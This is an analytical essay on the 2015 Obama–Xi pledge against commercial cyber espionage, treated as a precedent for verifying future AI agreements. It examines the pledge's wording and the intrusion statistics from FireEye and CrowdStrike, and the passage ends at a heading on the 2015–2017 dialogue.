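# The 2015 US–China cyber espionage agreement as a test of bilateral technology commitments

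## What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

The 2015 US–China cyber espionage agreement is a set of commitments that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House on 25 September 2015. The main commitment was that neither government would carry out, or knowingly support, hacking to steal business secrets in order to give companies a competitive advantage. Because states hack in secret, it remains in dispute whether the two governments kept this promise and how anyone would know. Observed Chinese intrusions fell around the time of the summit, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violations.

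The answer also matters for agreements on AI. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers have proposed much more ambitious arrangements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof processor on each AI chip that could enforce a set of rules, which might be set by the chip's owner or, at the other extreme, by a quorum of states. If states shared that power through secret cryptographic keys, each would depend on the others not to misuse their share in private. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary from May 2026, opposes any signed limits on AI because cheating would be easy and hard to detect, citing the naval treaty of 1922 and the Soviet germ-weapons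 programme. The 2015 agreement is a closer precedent because it involved the same two governments and a kind of conduct that leaves only partial traces.

### Intrusions, attribution and two kinds of spying

A network compromise is a successful remote entry into somebody else's computer network, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Investigators look for traces such as malicious programs, the addresses of the servers that controlled them, and the hours at which somebody typed commands. When several compromises share enough of these traces and hit similar targets, analysts assign them to one threat group and name it, though the people behind it may still be unknown. Attribution is the further step of identifying those people and whom they worked for. It usually rests on inference, since hackers copy and sell tools and can route their traffic through a third party's machine. A security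 company may be confident that the same group carried out two break-ins but much less sure that the group worked for a government.

American officials also distinguish spying by its purpose. They regard spying for national security as normal, even when it targets foreign companies, but object to spying that helps one firm beat another. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that US agencies do not steal foreign trade secrets on behalf of American companies or give those companies intelligence to make them more competitive. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung of Marine Corps University quote his statement in *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*, published in The Diplomat.

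The rule against commercial spying suited the United States, which made it. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), David Cohen, a CIA deputy director under Obama and Joe Biden, writes that Washington had long rejected intervention in private markets and that secretly helping chosen firms would have distorted them. He adds that a country with a technological lead had more to lose than to gain if commercial spying became legitimate. Governments without that lead behaved differently. French intelligence, for example, targeted American technology firms in the 1980s, even though France was a US ally.

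Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish spying for national security from spying for commercial gain. Brown and Yung, in The Diplomat, list the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Google, Microsoft, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund among the reported targets of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. Washington says it gathered economic information for national security, but foreign governments cannot check that claim. Chinese officials had treated a stronger economy as a matter of national security, so a separate category of commercial cyber espionage made little sense to them. The United States did not propose its norm against commercial cyber espionage to the UN expert group that reported on state behaviour in cyberspace in July 2015. Brown and Yung think Washington probably expected China and Russia to block it.

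### From the Mandiant report to the summit

The public dispute intensified in February 2013, when the American security company Mandiant attributed a hacking campaign against 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. That June, newspapers began publishing documents on American surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and Beijing could now answer American accusations by pointing to American spying. Obama and Xi held their first summit the same week, at the Sunnylands estate in California, and hacking stayed on their agenda afterwards.

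On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking six American entities in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) quotes Attorney General Eric Holder, who called these the first charges against a state actor for such hacking. Prosecutors said the officers belonged to Unit 61398 and had taken technical data and information about trade negotiations. China lodged a formal complaint and accused Washington of a double standard.

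In 2015 Americans learned that intruders, apparently Chinese, had taken records on some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The United States distinguishes spying on governments from stealing commercial secrets, and by that standard the theft was legitimate espionage. In *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations recalls that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them" for it. The breach still angered Americans, and their anger helped produce an agreement on commercial spying. Brown and Yung argue that it persuaded Chinese officials that Washington was ready to impose economic sanctions.

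Obama had already authorised sanctions for hacking in Executive Order 13694, signed on 1 April 2015. The order allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of any person or organisation responsible for, or complicit in, serious hacking from abroad, including large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It also barred sanctioned people from entering the United States. Rollins and colleagues noted that, as of mid-October 2015, the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the order.

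In the weeks before Xi's visit, leaks to the press suggested that the White House was considering sanctions on Chinese individuals and entities that benefited from cyber theft. In the second week of September, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for talks with American security officials. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets an act of aggression that had to stop. The *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested some hackers before the summit, but the US government did not confirm this. Segal relays a suggestion by outside experts that those arrested had supplied malicious software to the PLA but had not operated it themselves.

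Segal leaves open whether China had changed its mind or was acting tactically to save a summit that mattered to Xi. Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, lists some more charitable possible explanations: Chinese state firms could themselves fall victim to theft, or Xi had concluded that the country no longer needed a practice that damaged its reputation. The timing suggests that the sanctions threat was the immediate cause, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

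### The pledge, word by word

The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015) explains that the two sides negotiated identical bullet points on cyber security, which each then published separately. The two presidents signed no treaty, and their governments issued no joint statement. Obama spoke of a "common understanding". The American version appears in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), which also covers ivory imports and a year of tourism but contains nothing on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. The agreement is best understood as a political commitment. A breach may damage trust in a government or bring retaliation, but the other side cannot take it to court.

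The pledge is one sentence. Under it, neither government may "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", a term that covers trade secrets and confidential business data, when done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Anyone who alleges a breach has to prove that intellectual property was stolen by cyber means, that a government conducted or knowingly supported the theft, and that the theft was intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

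To show that a government *conducted* a theft, the accuser must show that the intruder took protected business information, beyond breaking into a network. The theft must also be cyber-enabled, which excludes an engineer carrying blueprints home in a bag. The accuser must then show that the hackers were acting for the government and not, for example, as soldiers hacking for private income in their spare time. The text does not define "government", so if a Chinese state-owned enterprise hired hackers for its own purposes, lawyers could argue either way about whether the government had acted.

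The words *knowingly support* extend the pledge to contractors, criminal gangs and amateurs, provided that the state helped them and knew what it was helping. Money, tools, a list of targets or protection from the police would all be evidence of help. Knowledge is harder to prove, since an official who buys access to foreign networks in bulk may avoid asking where it comes from. Merely failing to stop private hackers seems to fall outside the pledge. In The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama accepts Xi's point that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama wanted the state not to sponsor such activity and to enforce the law once it learned of private offenders. A warning from the other government therefore has some value as evidence, because a government that has received names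 and server addresses can no longer claim not to know, although doing nothing is still not quite the same as support.

The words about intent narrow the pledge most, because the accuser has to show why the theft was committed. If a Chinese company later sold a similar product, that would only suggest commercial intent, since the company might have developed the product independently or benefited by chance from something stolen for the army. An order naming a company as the customer would be much stronger evidence, as would a transfer of files from the intruders to a firm or the theft of material with no plausible military use, such as a rival's bid. The clause does not specify how to treat mixed motives. Because it contains neither "sole" nor "main", it could be read to cover any theft in which commercial advantage was one of the aims, or only thefts in which that aim was decisive.

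Obama and Xi described the pledge differently when they spoke. Obama shortened the last part to "for commercial advantage". Xi, through an interpreter, left it out and said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Three days earlier, in Seattle, he had said that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", or encourage or support anyone else's attempts, without limiting this to knowing support. Taken literally, his words went further than what his negotiators had agreed. But in Seattle he also described both commercial cybertheft and the hacking of government networks as crimes that the law must punish. The Congressional Research Service thought that the written pledge appeared to signal China's first acceptance of the American distinction between spying for commercial advantage and other spying. That reading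 depends on the phrase about commercial advantage, which Xi left out at the press conference.

By their own accounts, neither government had any commercial espionage to stop when they made the agreement. Obama said on the day of the announcement that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, and China had always denied doing so.

### A stolen navigation program

A hypothetical case shows how the tests combine. Suppose an American company writes software that keeps an aircraft on course when satellite signals fail. Armies want it for missiles and parcel carriers for delivery drones. A threat group with a long record of attacking military targets breaks into the company's network and copies the source code. Two years later, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer of both missiles and civilian drones releases a delivery drone that steers in much the same way and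 costs less.

The company's logs may show that its systems were compromised and its code copied, and good attribution may show that the PLA did it. Intent is harder to prove, because Beijing can reply that the army took the code for its missiles, which is the kind of spying Washington defends when it does it itself. Brown and Yung raised this difficulty in The Diplomat. A state may steal weapons technology for military reasons and still bring profit to the arms manufacturer, or steal medical or energy technology for a company and also benefit national security.

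What else the intruders took might help show their purpose. If they also took the price list and the names of civilian customers, a purely military explanation becomes hard to believe. If they took only the code, the accuser needs to know who asked for it. That probably requires an intercepted order, a defector or a leaked file, and intelligence services seldom want to publish such evidence.

On a literal reading, the pledge covers only the state's intent at the time of the theft. If the army did take the code for use in missiles, and an official passed a copy to the drone division a year later, the hand-over would not be a breach. Clapper's rule would forbid the equivalent in America, because it covers what agencies do with intelligence after they have collected it.

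The example works just as well with the two countries reversed. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that competition with China was economic and that Chinese companies in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. His reason, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, was that much of the relevant information is now in the private sector. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, relaying the *New York Times* account in *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, added that American officials had long admitted in private that legitimate espionage was hard to define.

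China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of ignoring its own rules. Its statement, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), cites a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order, which both prohibit collecting foreign trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. The accusation goes beyond the reported remarks. Spying on a company does not in itself break those rules or the pledge, and neither account describes Ellis offering secrets to American firms. Still, once economic competition itself counts as a security threat, a rule based on the purpose of spying prohibits little, and the American position comes close to the one China held before 2015.

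Cohen wants to completely end the ban on using intelligence to give American companies a competitive edge, which would directly contradict the pledge if the spying used computer networks. Minval Politika's *В США предложили новую стратегию против Китая* summarises a reply in *Foreign Affairs* that puts the likely gains well below Cohen's estimate and the downsides well above it.

### The other commitments, and the gaps

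Around the pledge the two governments placed some machinery, most of it about police work:

- Each side should respond in good time when the other asks for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. Each also agreed to cooperate, as far as its own laws allow, in investigating cybercrime, collecting electronic evidence and stopping attacks from its territory.
- A dialogue at ministerial level would meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, to review how promptly and how well each side was answering such requests.
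- A hotline would take up problems that arose over the requests.
- A group of senior experts would discuss norms of state behaviour in cyberspace.

Ministers in the dialogue were to review how requests were handled, but nobody was assigned to review whether the pledge itself was being kept. The fact sheet names the Chinese participants: the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security (MSS, the civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the state internet office. It does not name the PLA, although Washington had indicted PLA officers the year before. Rollins and colleagues mention that observers worried the agreement might not reflect the army's intentions, and the PLA's absence from the list offered no reassurance. The dialogue first met on schedule in December 2015, when the two sides agreed on guidelines for requests, planned practice exercises for the spring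 and committed to writing procedures for the hotline.

The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have prohibited another theft like the one from the Office of Personnel Management. Both governments have continued that kind of spying, and Trump has said so openly. When reporters asked him after the Beijing summit of May 2026 whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he replied that "what they do, we do too", a remark that CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls unprecedented.

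The text also does not define its terms, even "theft" and "support". It gives neither side a right to inspect anything, and it sets no penalty. Obama addressed penalties unilaterally. He said the United States would use prosecutions and sanctions against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", and would aim them at individuals and entities, not at governments. The party that claimed an injury would therefore also decide whether there had been one and what the penalty should be. When a reporter asked Xi whether China would respond with sanctions of its own, he did not say, but asked Washington to raise its concerns through existing channels and not to politicise the issue.

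### Mussington's missing framework

David Mussington, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, published his criticism of the agreement on 18 November 2015, less than eight weeks after the summit. He asked what sort of agreement it could be if neither side sought to verify it. There were already reports of new attacks on Western firms by groups apparently operating from China. Without agreed measures, nobody could say whether these were violations, leftovers from old operations or something the pledge allowed. He also asked whether the operational data of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, counted as protected business information or was a legitimate target for foreign intelligence.

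As a remedy, he proposed a compliance framework with agreed facts and definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes, even those it could not resolve. He saw little reason to believe that such a framework existed out of public view, as people had at first thought it might. The framework would have to detect changes in how hackers behave after the agreement, as well as changes in their attack platforms, the covert servers and tools from which they work, that would point to new preparations.

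Tracking both break-ins and the hackers' servers and web addresses reveals more than tracking either alone. If break-ins stop but the hackers keep renting servers and registering new web addresses, they have probably paused. If known servers go offline and unfamiliar ones multiply, the same people may have moved somewhere less visible. Only a decline in both suggests that the hacking has ended, and even then the hackers may just have become harder to detect.

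Mussington expected other benefits. If an old operation that nobody had yet shut down came to light, the two sides would have a way to explain it without wrecking relations. The national computer emergency response teams could trade technical data on uncontroversial crimes. Records of losses might one day support claims for redress. Without a framework, he warned, deterrence would weaken, since thieves would still face little risk of successful and "objective" attribution. Mussington had good reason to put "objective" in quotation marks, because the accused can dismiss a finding as partisan when only the victim's government names the culprit.

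Both detection tasks in Mussington's scheme concern activity, not intent, so even a perfect record of who had broken into what would not settle the navigation case. He also says little about what each side would have to reveal. To convince China, Washington would need to show how it watched Chinese hackers, and a reciprocal arrangement would give Beijing some view of the NSA's operations. It is hard to imagine either country's intelligence service agreeing to that in 2015. Mussington was writing about risks to American firms and data, and he does not discuss how China might check on the United States.

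He made a stronger case about the consequences of having no framework. He predicted that governments would have less data on attackers and losses, and that the data would be of lower quality. As a possible substitute, he suggested that private companies that sell information about cyber threats might be able to document a baseline of risks, costs and behaviour.

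## What security companies' intrusion counts show

Security companies were already publishing this kind of evidence when Mussington wrote. They see intrusions because customers install their software or hire them to investigate afterwards. Two American firms supplied most of the public evidence on the pledge's first year. CrowdStrike said in October 2015 that Chinese hackers were behaving as before. FireEye reported in June 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen steeply, but that the decline had begun more than a year before the summit. Neither report counted American intrusions into Chinese companies, so they cover only China's compliance.

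### Seven companies in three weeks

CrowdStrike said on 19 October 2015 that hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American companies since the summit. Five were technology companies and two made drugs (Menn 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after Obama and Xi announced the agreement. CrowdStrike said it had stopped the intruders before they took any company secrets. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said, "We've seen no change in behavior" (Dilanian 2015, *Cybersecurity firm*).

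Alperovitch told Menn that he based the attribution partly on the hackers' servers and software. The software included Derusbi, a malicious program that analysts had also found in attacks on a Virginia defence contractor and on the health insurer Anthem. CrowdStrike recognised several threat groups, including Deep Panda, which it had followed for years. But Dilanian noted that the company did not explain in detail how it had linked the intrusions to China. Alperovitch also told the technology magazine eWEEK that CrowdStrike had no specific information on the hackers' chain of command.

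CrowdStrike inferred the purpose of the attempts from the victims' industries, arguing that breaking into technology and drug companies would mainly be useful for stealing trade secrets. The emptywheel blog post *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) objects that states also hack such companies for security reasons. China broke into Google to spy on dissidents, and the United States broke into Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, to find ways into its products. A leaked 2009 State Department cable listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure, so Beijing could claim a similar interest in American drug makers.

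The objection is a good one given the pledge's wording. CrowdStrike had blocked the intruders, so nobody could examine which files they chose or who later used them. The attempts may still have been economic espionage, as emptywheel accepts. FireEye's spokesman told Menn that it was premature to call the activity economic espionage so soon.

It is also unclear whether seven companies in three weeks was a lot. *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (Carr, 2015) quotes CrowdStrike's original post, which covered the previous 30 days and warned that its list was not exhaustive. Detecting a change would require a comparable figure for the same customers over a longer period before the summit. Some of the hackers were also trying again to get back into networks after earlier attempts had failed, which looks more like old operations continuing than a new campaign.

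CrowdStrike later changed its view. Joseph Chua traces the change in his master's thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017). In October 2016 Alperovitch called the change in China's behaviour the biggest success in the field in 30 years. That December he confirmed Obama's statement that Chinese economic cyber espionage had decreased but not ended. His first report is therefore best read as evidence that Chinese groups did not stop at once.

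### FireEye's 72 groups

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered a much longer period, from February 2013 to May 2016. It reviewed 72 threat groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. The data came from Mandiant's investigations, a monitoring service for customers, and threat data from FireEye's own products. FireEye counted only network compromises, so it would have excluded the blocked attempts that alarmed CrowdStrike.

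FireEye identified 262 compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 at organisations in 25 other countries, led by Britain and Japan. One victim was a privately held Chinese conglomerate. The total includes break-ins at government bodies, which the pledge does not protect, although press accounts often described the whole series as attacks on companies.

Some accounts also got the dates wrong. FireEye's text is easy to misread because it gives the figure of 262 compromises for "that time period" just after mentioning the decline that began in mid-2014. Greene, in *FireEye*, assigned all 262 to the months since the pledge. FireEye's monthly graph rules this out. FireEye printed the graph without the underlying values, but Chua estimated by eye that there were about ten active compromises in September 2015 and about three in May 2016. Even at ten new compromises a month, those nine months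 would total only 90. The 262 almost certainly covers the whole period from February 2013.

The graph counts the compromises active in each month, not the new ones, so a break-in that lasted from January to June is counted in all six months. The straight line that Chua fitted to the graph implies an average of about 43 active compromises a month. Over 40 months, the monthly counts add up to about 1,700, so as a rough estimate, the 262 compromises were active for an average of six to seven months. The total can therefore stay up for months after a group stops breaking into new networks. The counts for the last few months are also probably too low, because investigators preparing a report for June 2016 had had little time to discover break-ins from that spring. This would make the decline after the pledge look larger than it was.

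FireEye found that 13 groups had compromised corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* compares this with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that FireEye tracked in 2013. The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because a company may track groups that are not breaking into businesses in those regions.

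FireEye also published ten short entries on what these groups did:

- In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no theft, although one of the groups had earlier gone after the workstation of a leading researcher at another chip company.
- At a European consulting company, a group prepared to remove files on technology used in American military projects.
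- At an American healthcare organisation, a group installed a backdoor, a hidden means of getting in again.
- At an American aerospace company, a group explored the network and collected passwords in September and October 2015, the weeks around the summit.

Two of the entries closely resemble the hypothetical theft of a navigation program. Between August 2015 and March 2016, a group entered an American high-tech company and began compressing data about navigational software, probably to take it out. Another group had been inside an American software company in December 2012. It returned in 2014 to package data on navigational projects, and in early 2016 it looked at files from the same project without removing any. FireEye also says navigational technology is hard to classify without knowing how the data are used.

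FireEye's ten entries include no observed case of business files leaving a network after the pledge. Since the pledge prohibits theft but not entry, the list does not document a completed violation. This offers little reassurance, because hackers who install backdoors and gather passwords usually mean to come back, and investigators do not always see files leave.

The groups did not all change in the same way, as they might have if they had received a common order. From mid-2014 to June 2016, one group kept compromising chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools and servers. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. A third apparently stopped attacking American organisations but continued to take over servers in the United States, presumably as bases for attacks elsewhere, and compromised organisations in Taiwan,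 India and Japan. A count of American victims would miss the third group's continued activity, and Mussington wanted to track attack platforms as well as break-ins for this kind of case.

### How much of the fall came from the pledge

According to FCW, FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Using 70 for the first month and Chua's reading of three for the last gives a fall of 96%. The pledge came between the two dates, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall to it.

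Most of that fall came too early to be attributed to the agreement. By Chua's reading, the count was already down to 15 in August 2015, the last full month before the summit. The remaining 12 of the 67 came later, and some of that decline might have happened anyway, because the count was already falling.

Projecting the earlier decline forward gives an estimate of how much the pledge reduced compromises. The count halved between April and December 2014, from 70 to 35. If it had kept halving every eight months, it would have been about 17 or 18 in August 2015 and about eight in May 2016. The actual counts were 15 and three, so on this projection the pledge accounts for at most five fewer compromises in May 2016. If the count had instead kept falling by 35 every eight months, it would have reached zero in August 2015, and the pledge would account for none of the decline.

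| What would have happened without the pledge | Expected count, May 2016 | Reduction credited to the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Count stays at its April 2014 level | 70 | 67 |
| Count stays at its August 2015 level | 15 | 12 |
| Count keeps halving every eight months | 8 | 5 |
| Count keeps falling by the same number each month | 0 | None |

The result depends on where the earlier decline starts. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak, just over 70 active compromises, in September 2013. The count halved over the next 15 months. At that pace, about 16 compromises would still have been active in May 2016, 13 more than Chua read from the graph. But this slower trend also predicts 24 for August 2015, when the actual count was 15, so the count had dropped well below the trend before the two presidents made the pledge.

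Part of that early drop may still be related to the agreement. FireEye said that breaches fell most sharply in the run-up to it, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), and thought somebody might have arranged the lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. If Chinese officials were restraining hackers while they negotiated, a projection that starts from August 2015 counts an effect of the negotiations as something that would have happened anyway. The threat of sanctions peaked in the same weeks, and a monthly count cannot separate its effect from that of the negotiations.

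A projection also cannot show that the earlier decline would have continued. Perhaps the easy reductions had already been made by August 2015 and the count would have stayed at 15 without the pledge. The pledge would then account for the full reduction of 12. The calculation does rule out the popular claim that the pledge caused a 90% fall.

### Chua's case for an acceleration

Chua accepted that the decline began before the agreement but concluded that the agreement accelerated it. He also complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the agreement's results cited FireEye's graph and that nobody had tested it. As of December 2017, he knew of no other source that gave a separate figure for the volume of Chinese attacks.

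Chua compared two nine-month periods. The number of compromises fell from 35 to 15 (57%) between December 2014 and August 2015, and from ten to three (70%) between September 2015 and May 2016. The second drop was smaller in absolute terms, at seven compromises compared with 20, but Chua thought the percentages more informative.

Chua's percentages are sensitive to small errors because the counts are so low. If the true count for May 2016 was four, the second fall was 60%, and the decline barely accelerated. Chua read the figure by eye from a graph whose scale went up to 80, and FCW reported only that it was below five.

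Chua also found that the monthly count became steadier. Its standard deviation, which measures how widely the figures spread around their average, ranged from about three to 24 before the agreement and averaged about two afterwards. He took this as a sign of lasting change, but most of the new steadiness probably just reflects the lower level, because a count that stays between three and ten has much less room to vary than one between 15 and 70.

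To check FireEye's figures, Chua used Hackmageddon, a blog where the security engineer Paolo Passeri has logged cyberattacks around the world since 2011. The log recorded an average of 73 attacks a month in 2014, 85 in 2015 and 88.5 in 2016, so growth slowed from 16% to 4%. Chua reasoned that if China was responsible for a large share of attacks and everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, the slowdown pointed to Chinese restraint.

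That is a large assumption. If the number of logged attacks had grown by 16% again in 2016, it would have averaged about 98 a month, so the argument rests on a difference of nine or ten attacks a month from unspecified countries. A few criminal gangs could account for that difference. Chua himself concluded that a worldwide total was not a reliable measure of the agreement's effects.

Chua found better support in other companies' reports. Symantec, another American security company, wrote in April 2017 that detections of Chinese espionage malware had dropped considerably after the agreement. Symantec has its own customers and sensors, so its report gives some independent support to FireEye's finding, though Chua notes that it gave no specific numbers. He also cites the telecoms company Verizon's count of cyber-espionage incidents, which is not specific to China. It fell from 548 in 2014 to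 247 in 2015, then rose to 328 in 2016.

#### Scoring the damage

Fewer intrusions could still do as much harm if hackers chose their targets better. To examine this, Chua adapted a method from the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who had proposed seven criteria for deciding whether a cyber operation amounts to a use of force: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability, presumptive legitimacy and responsibility. Chua scored each incident from one to 100 on each criterion, with higher scores meant to represent worse violations of the agreement. For severity, he estimated the economic damage. For presumptive legitimacy, he scored civilian targets higher than military ones, and for responsibility, he judged how firmly the evidence tied an incident to Chinese actors.

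He then plotted the scores by date and fitted straight lines. Severity declined slowly, which he considered promising, and analysts became better at identifying Chinese hackers. But the damage became harder to measure and the targets became increasingly civilian, the opposite of what the pledge was supposed to achieve.

The method cannot test the pledge with the incidents Chua had. His text refers to 16 incidents and his appendix lists 23, of which only one began after September 2015. That intrusion, at the financial software company SS&C Technologies in September 2016, scored only 15 out of 100 for evidence of Chinese responsibility. The other 22 had ended before the summit. A downward trend across them can only show a decline in Chinese hacking before the agreement, and even that depends on the scores, which Chua admits are fairly subjective.

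### Hidden intrusions and changing customers

A decline in detected intrusions may mean that hackers have become harder to catch. Former Homeland Security secretary Michael Chertoff told MIT Technology Review that superiors might have told Chinese hackers they could still steal valuable things if they were less obvious.

Concealment is a poor explanation for the whole fall. If Chinese groups still had 70 active compromises in May 2016 and FireEye saw only three, its ability to find them would have had to drop to less than a twentieth of what it was two years earlier. Other companies would have had to stop detecting them at about the same time. Hackers also remained visible outside the United States, where a group that had learned to hide would presumably have hidden too. Reuters quotes Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky as saying that a group known as Mirage or APT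 15 seemed to have ended a spree of attacks on the American energy sector and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and former Soviet republics.

But concealment could easily account for the part of the decline that might be due to the pledge. Under the halving projection, that part is five compromises, so concealment would explain it if FireEye missed just five more than it would have missed in 2014.

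Chua dismissed the idea that Chinese hackers had become more sophisticated. He pointed to APT3, which was still using an old remote-access tool in 2016, and to APT10, which had adopted new tools but also relied on a publicly available one. These examples are biased because analysts recognise a group by its habits and tend to lose track of groups that change them. If a group changed its tools, servers and targets at the same time, analysts might count it as a new, unattributed group or miss it entirely.

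Changes in who does the hacking could have a similar effect. Meyers (2024), testifying to the Senate for CrowdStrike, described a notable shift from military institutions to commercial contractors affiliated with the MSS. When the work moves to new people, a count based on known groups falls even if total hacking does not, at least until analysts identify the new hackers.

A security company's customers also change. FireEye acknowledged that its visibility varied by region with its customer base, though it considered its data reasonably representative. Its report does not give the number of networks it watched each month. If a firm finds 20 compromises among 500 customers and later finds 20 among 1,000, the rate has halved but the count is the same. If its most frequently attacked customers leave for a competitor, the count falls even if the hackers change nothing. Customers who buy better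 protection after a bad breach also make their networks harder to enter, which would reduce successful compromises even if Beijing showed no restraint.

Commercial bias probably did not produce the decline. Chua warned that FireEye had an interest in reporting enough attacks to justify its business. FireEye instead reported a decline, which seems to have hurt the company. When FireEye announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity, according to MIT Technology Review.

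### What one compromise is worth

FireEye's graph weights every compromise equally, so a few hours inside an unimportant server add as much to a month's total as the theft of a complete product design. MIT Technology Review observed that FireEye was vague about details such as which files the attackers took, which means nobody can convert its count into losses.

The value of each intrusion may also have changed. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think-tank, told the magazine that Chinese hackers had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which they copied large amounts of data and sorted through them later, to more precise theft. Hackers looking for solar-panel designs, which might have military uses, would once have taken price lists too, making the intrusion look commercial. If they later took only the designs, analysts would see fewer apparent commercial thefts, though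 the hackers might still be getting everything they wanted.

A single theft ordered to help a company would break the pledge, even if all other hacking had stopped. A falling intrusion count makes it more likely that commercial theft was falling too, because the same groups carried out both commercial theft and other hacking, but it cannot show the purpose of any one operation or the state's role in it.

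FireEye was cautious about the state's role. It described a mixture of government and military hackers, contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals, and doubted that they all received the same level of state direction or support. FireEye and CrowdStrike told Reuters that they were confident the attacks came from the Chinese government or contractors it had hired. But a contractor may also hack for his own benefit, and the server logs may look much the same in both cases.

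The count of intrusions against American companies also leaves out hacking that moved to other countries, which is relevant because the pledge does not protect only American companies. FireEye and other firms saw Chinese groups turn towards Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. The targets were mainly political and military, but Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike also named the Mongolian mining industry. Spying on a mining company might serve a negotiation between governments or a Chinese buyer of copper, and Washington had less reason to care which when the company was not American.

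### From the 2018 rebound to 2026

By late 2017, CrowdStrike was seeing Chinese groups pursue selected Western targets. Its *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* describes an attempt that October to compromise a think-tank's web server, apparently to find material on a military research project. That would be ordinary espionage under the American distinction, but it fits Austin's account of more selective hacking.

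The following year CrowdStrike reported an increase in Chinese targeting. Its threat-hunting team, which looks for intruders in customers' networks, identified China as the most prolific state actor in the first half of 2018. This finding came from observed activity, but it is a ranking, so China could move into first place because it hacked more or because Russia and others hacked less. The ranking also covers all kinds of espionage, so it is stronger evidence of a rebound in Chinese hacking than of a return to commercial theft.

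Recent reports describe extensive intrusions into the kinds of company that hold valuable secrets. TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike Identifies New China-Nexus Espionage Actor* (2025) reports that a group called Warp Panda carried out multiple intrusions at US legal, technology and manufacturing organisations. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike warns of uptick in Silk Typhoon attacks this summer* links another group, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, to more than a dozen incident investigations since late spring.

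CrowdStrike's 2026 report on threats to the technology sector attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China. It says their operations appear to reflect an interest in technology development and intellectual property. As in October 2015, the company inferred purpose largely from the choice of targets.

In a press release on the same report, CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions against the sector to one North Korean group. That figure and China's 58% add up to more than 100%, so they must refer to different sets of intrusions. The release also says that Murky Panda affected more than 340 American organisations in a single campaign of password spraying, in which hackers try a few common passwords on many accounts. Organisations targeted in such a campaign were not necessarily compromised, so the 340 should not be added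 to FireEye's count of 262 network compromises. The 58% also does not show whether Chinese hacking has returned to its 2014 level, because China's share can rise while the number of intrusions falls.

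## What officials in Washington and Beijing concluded

Security companies could count break-ins, but they rarely saw who had ordered one or who received the files. Governments can find out more because their intelligence services can intercept orders, and the agreement gave ministers a forum in which to question each other. By the end of November 2018, the Justice Department, a senior NSA official and the US Trade Representative had all publicly accused China of breaking the agreement. They published little of what they knew, and China denied the accusation.

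### The dialogue, 2015 to 2017

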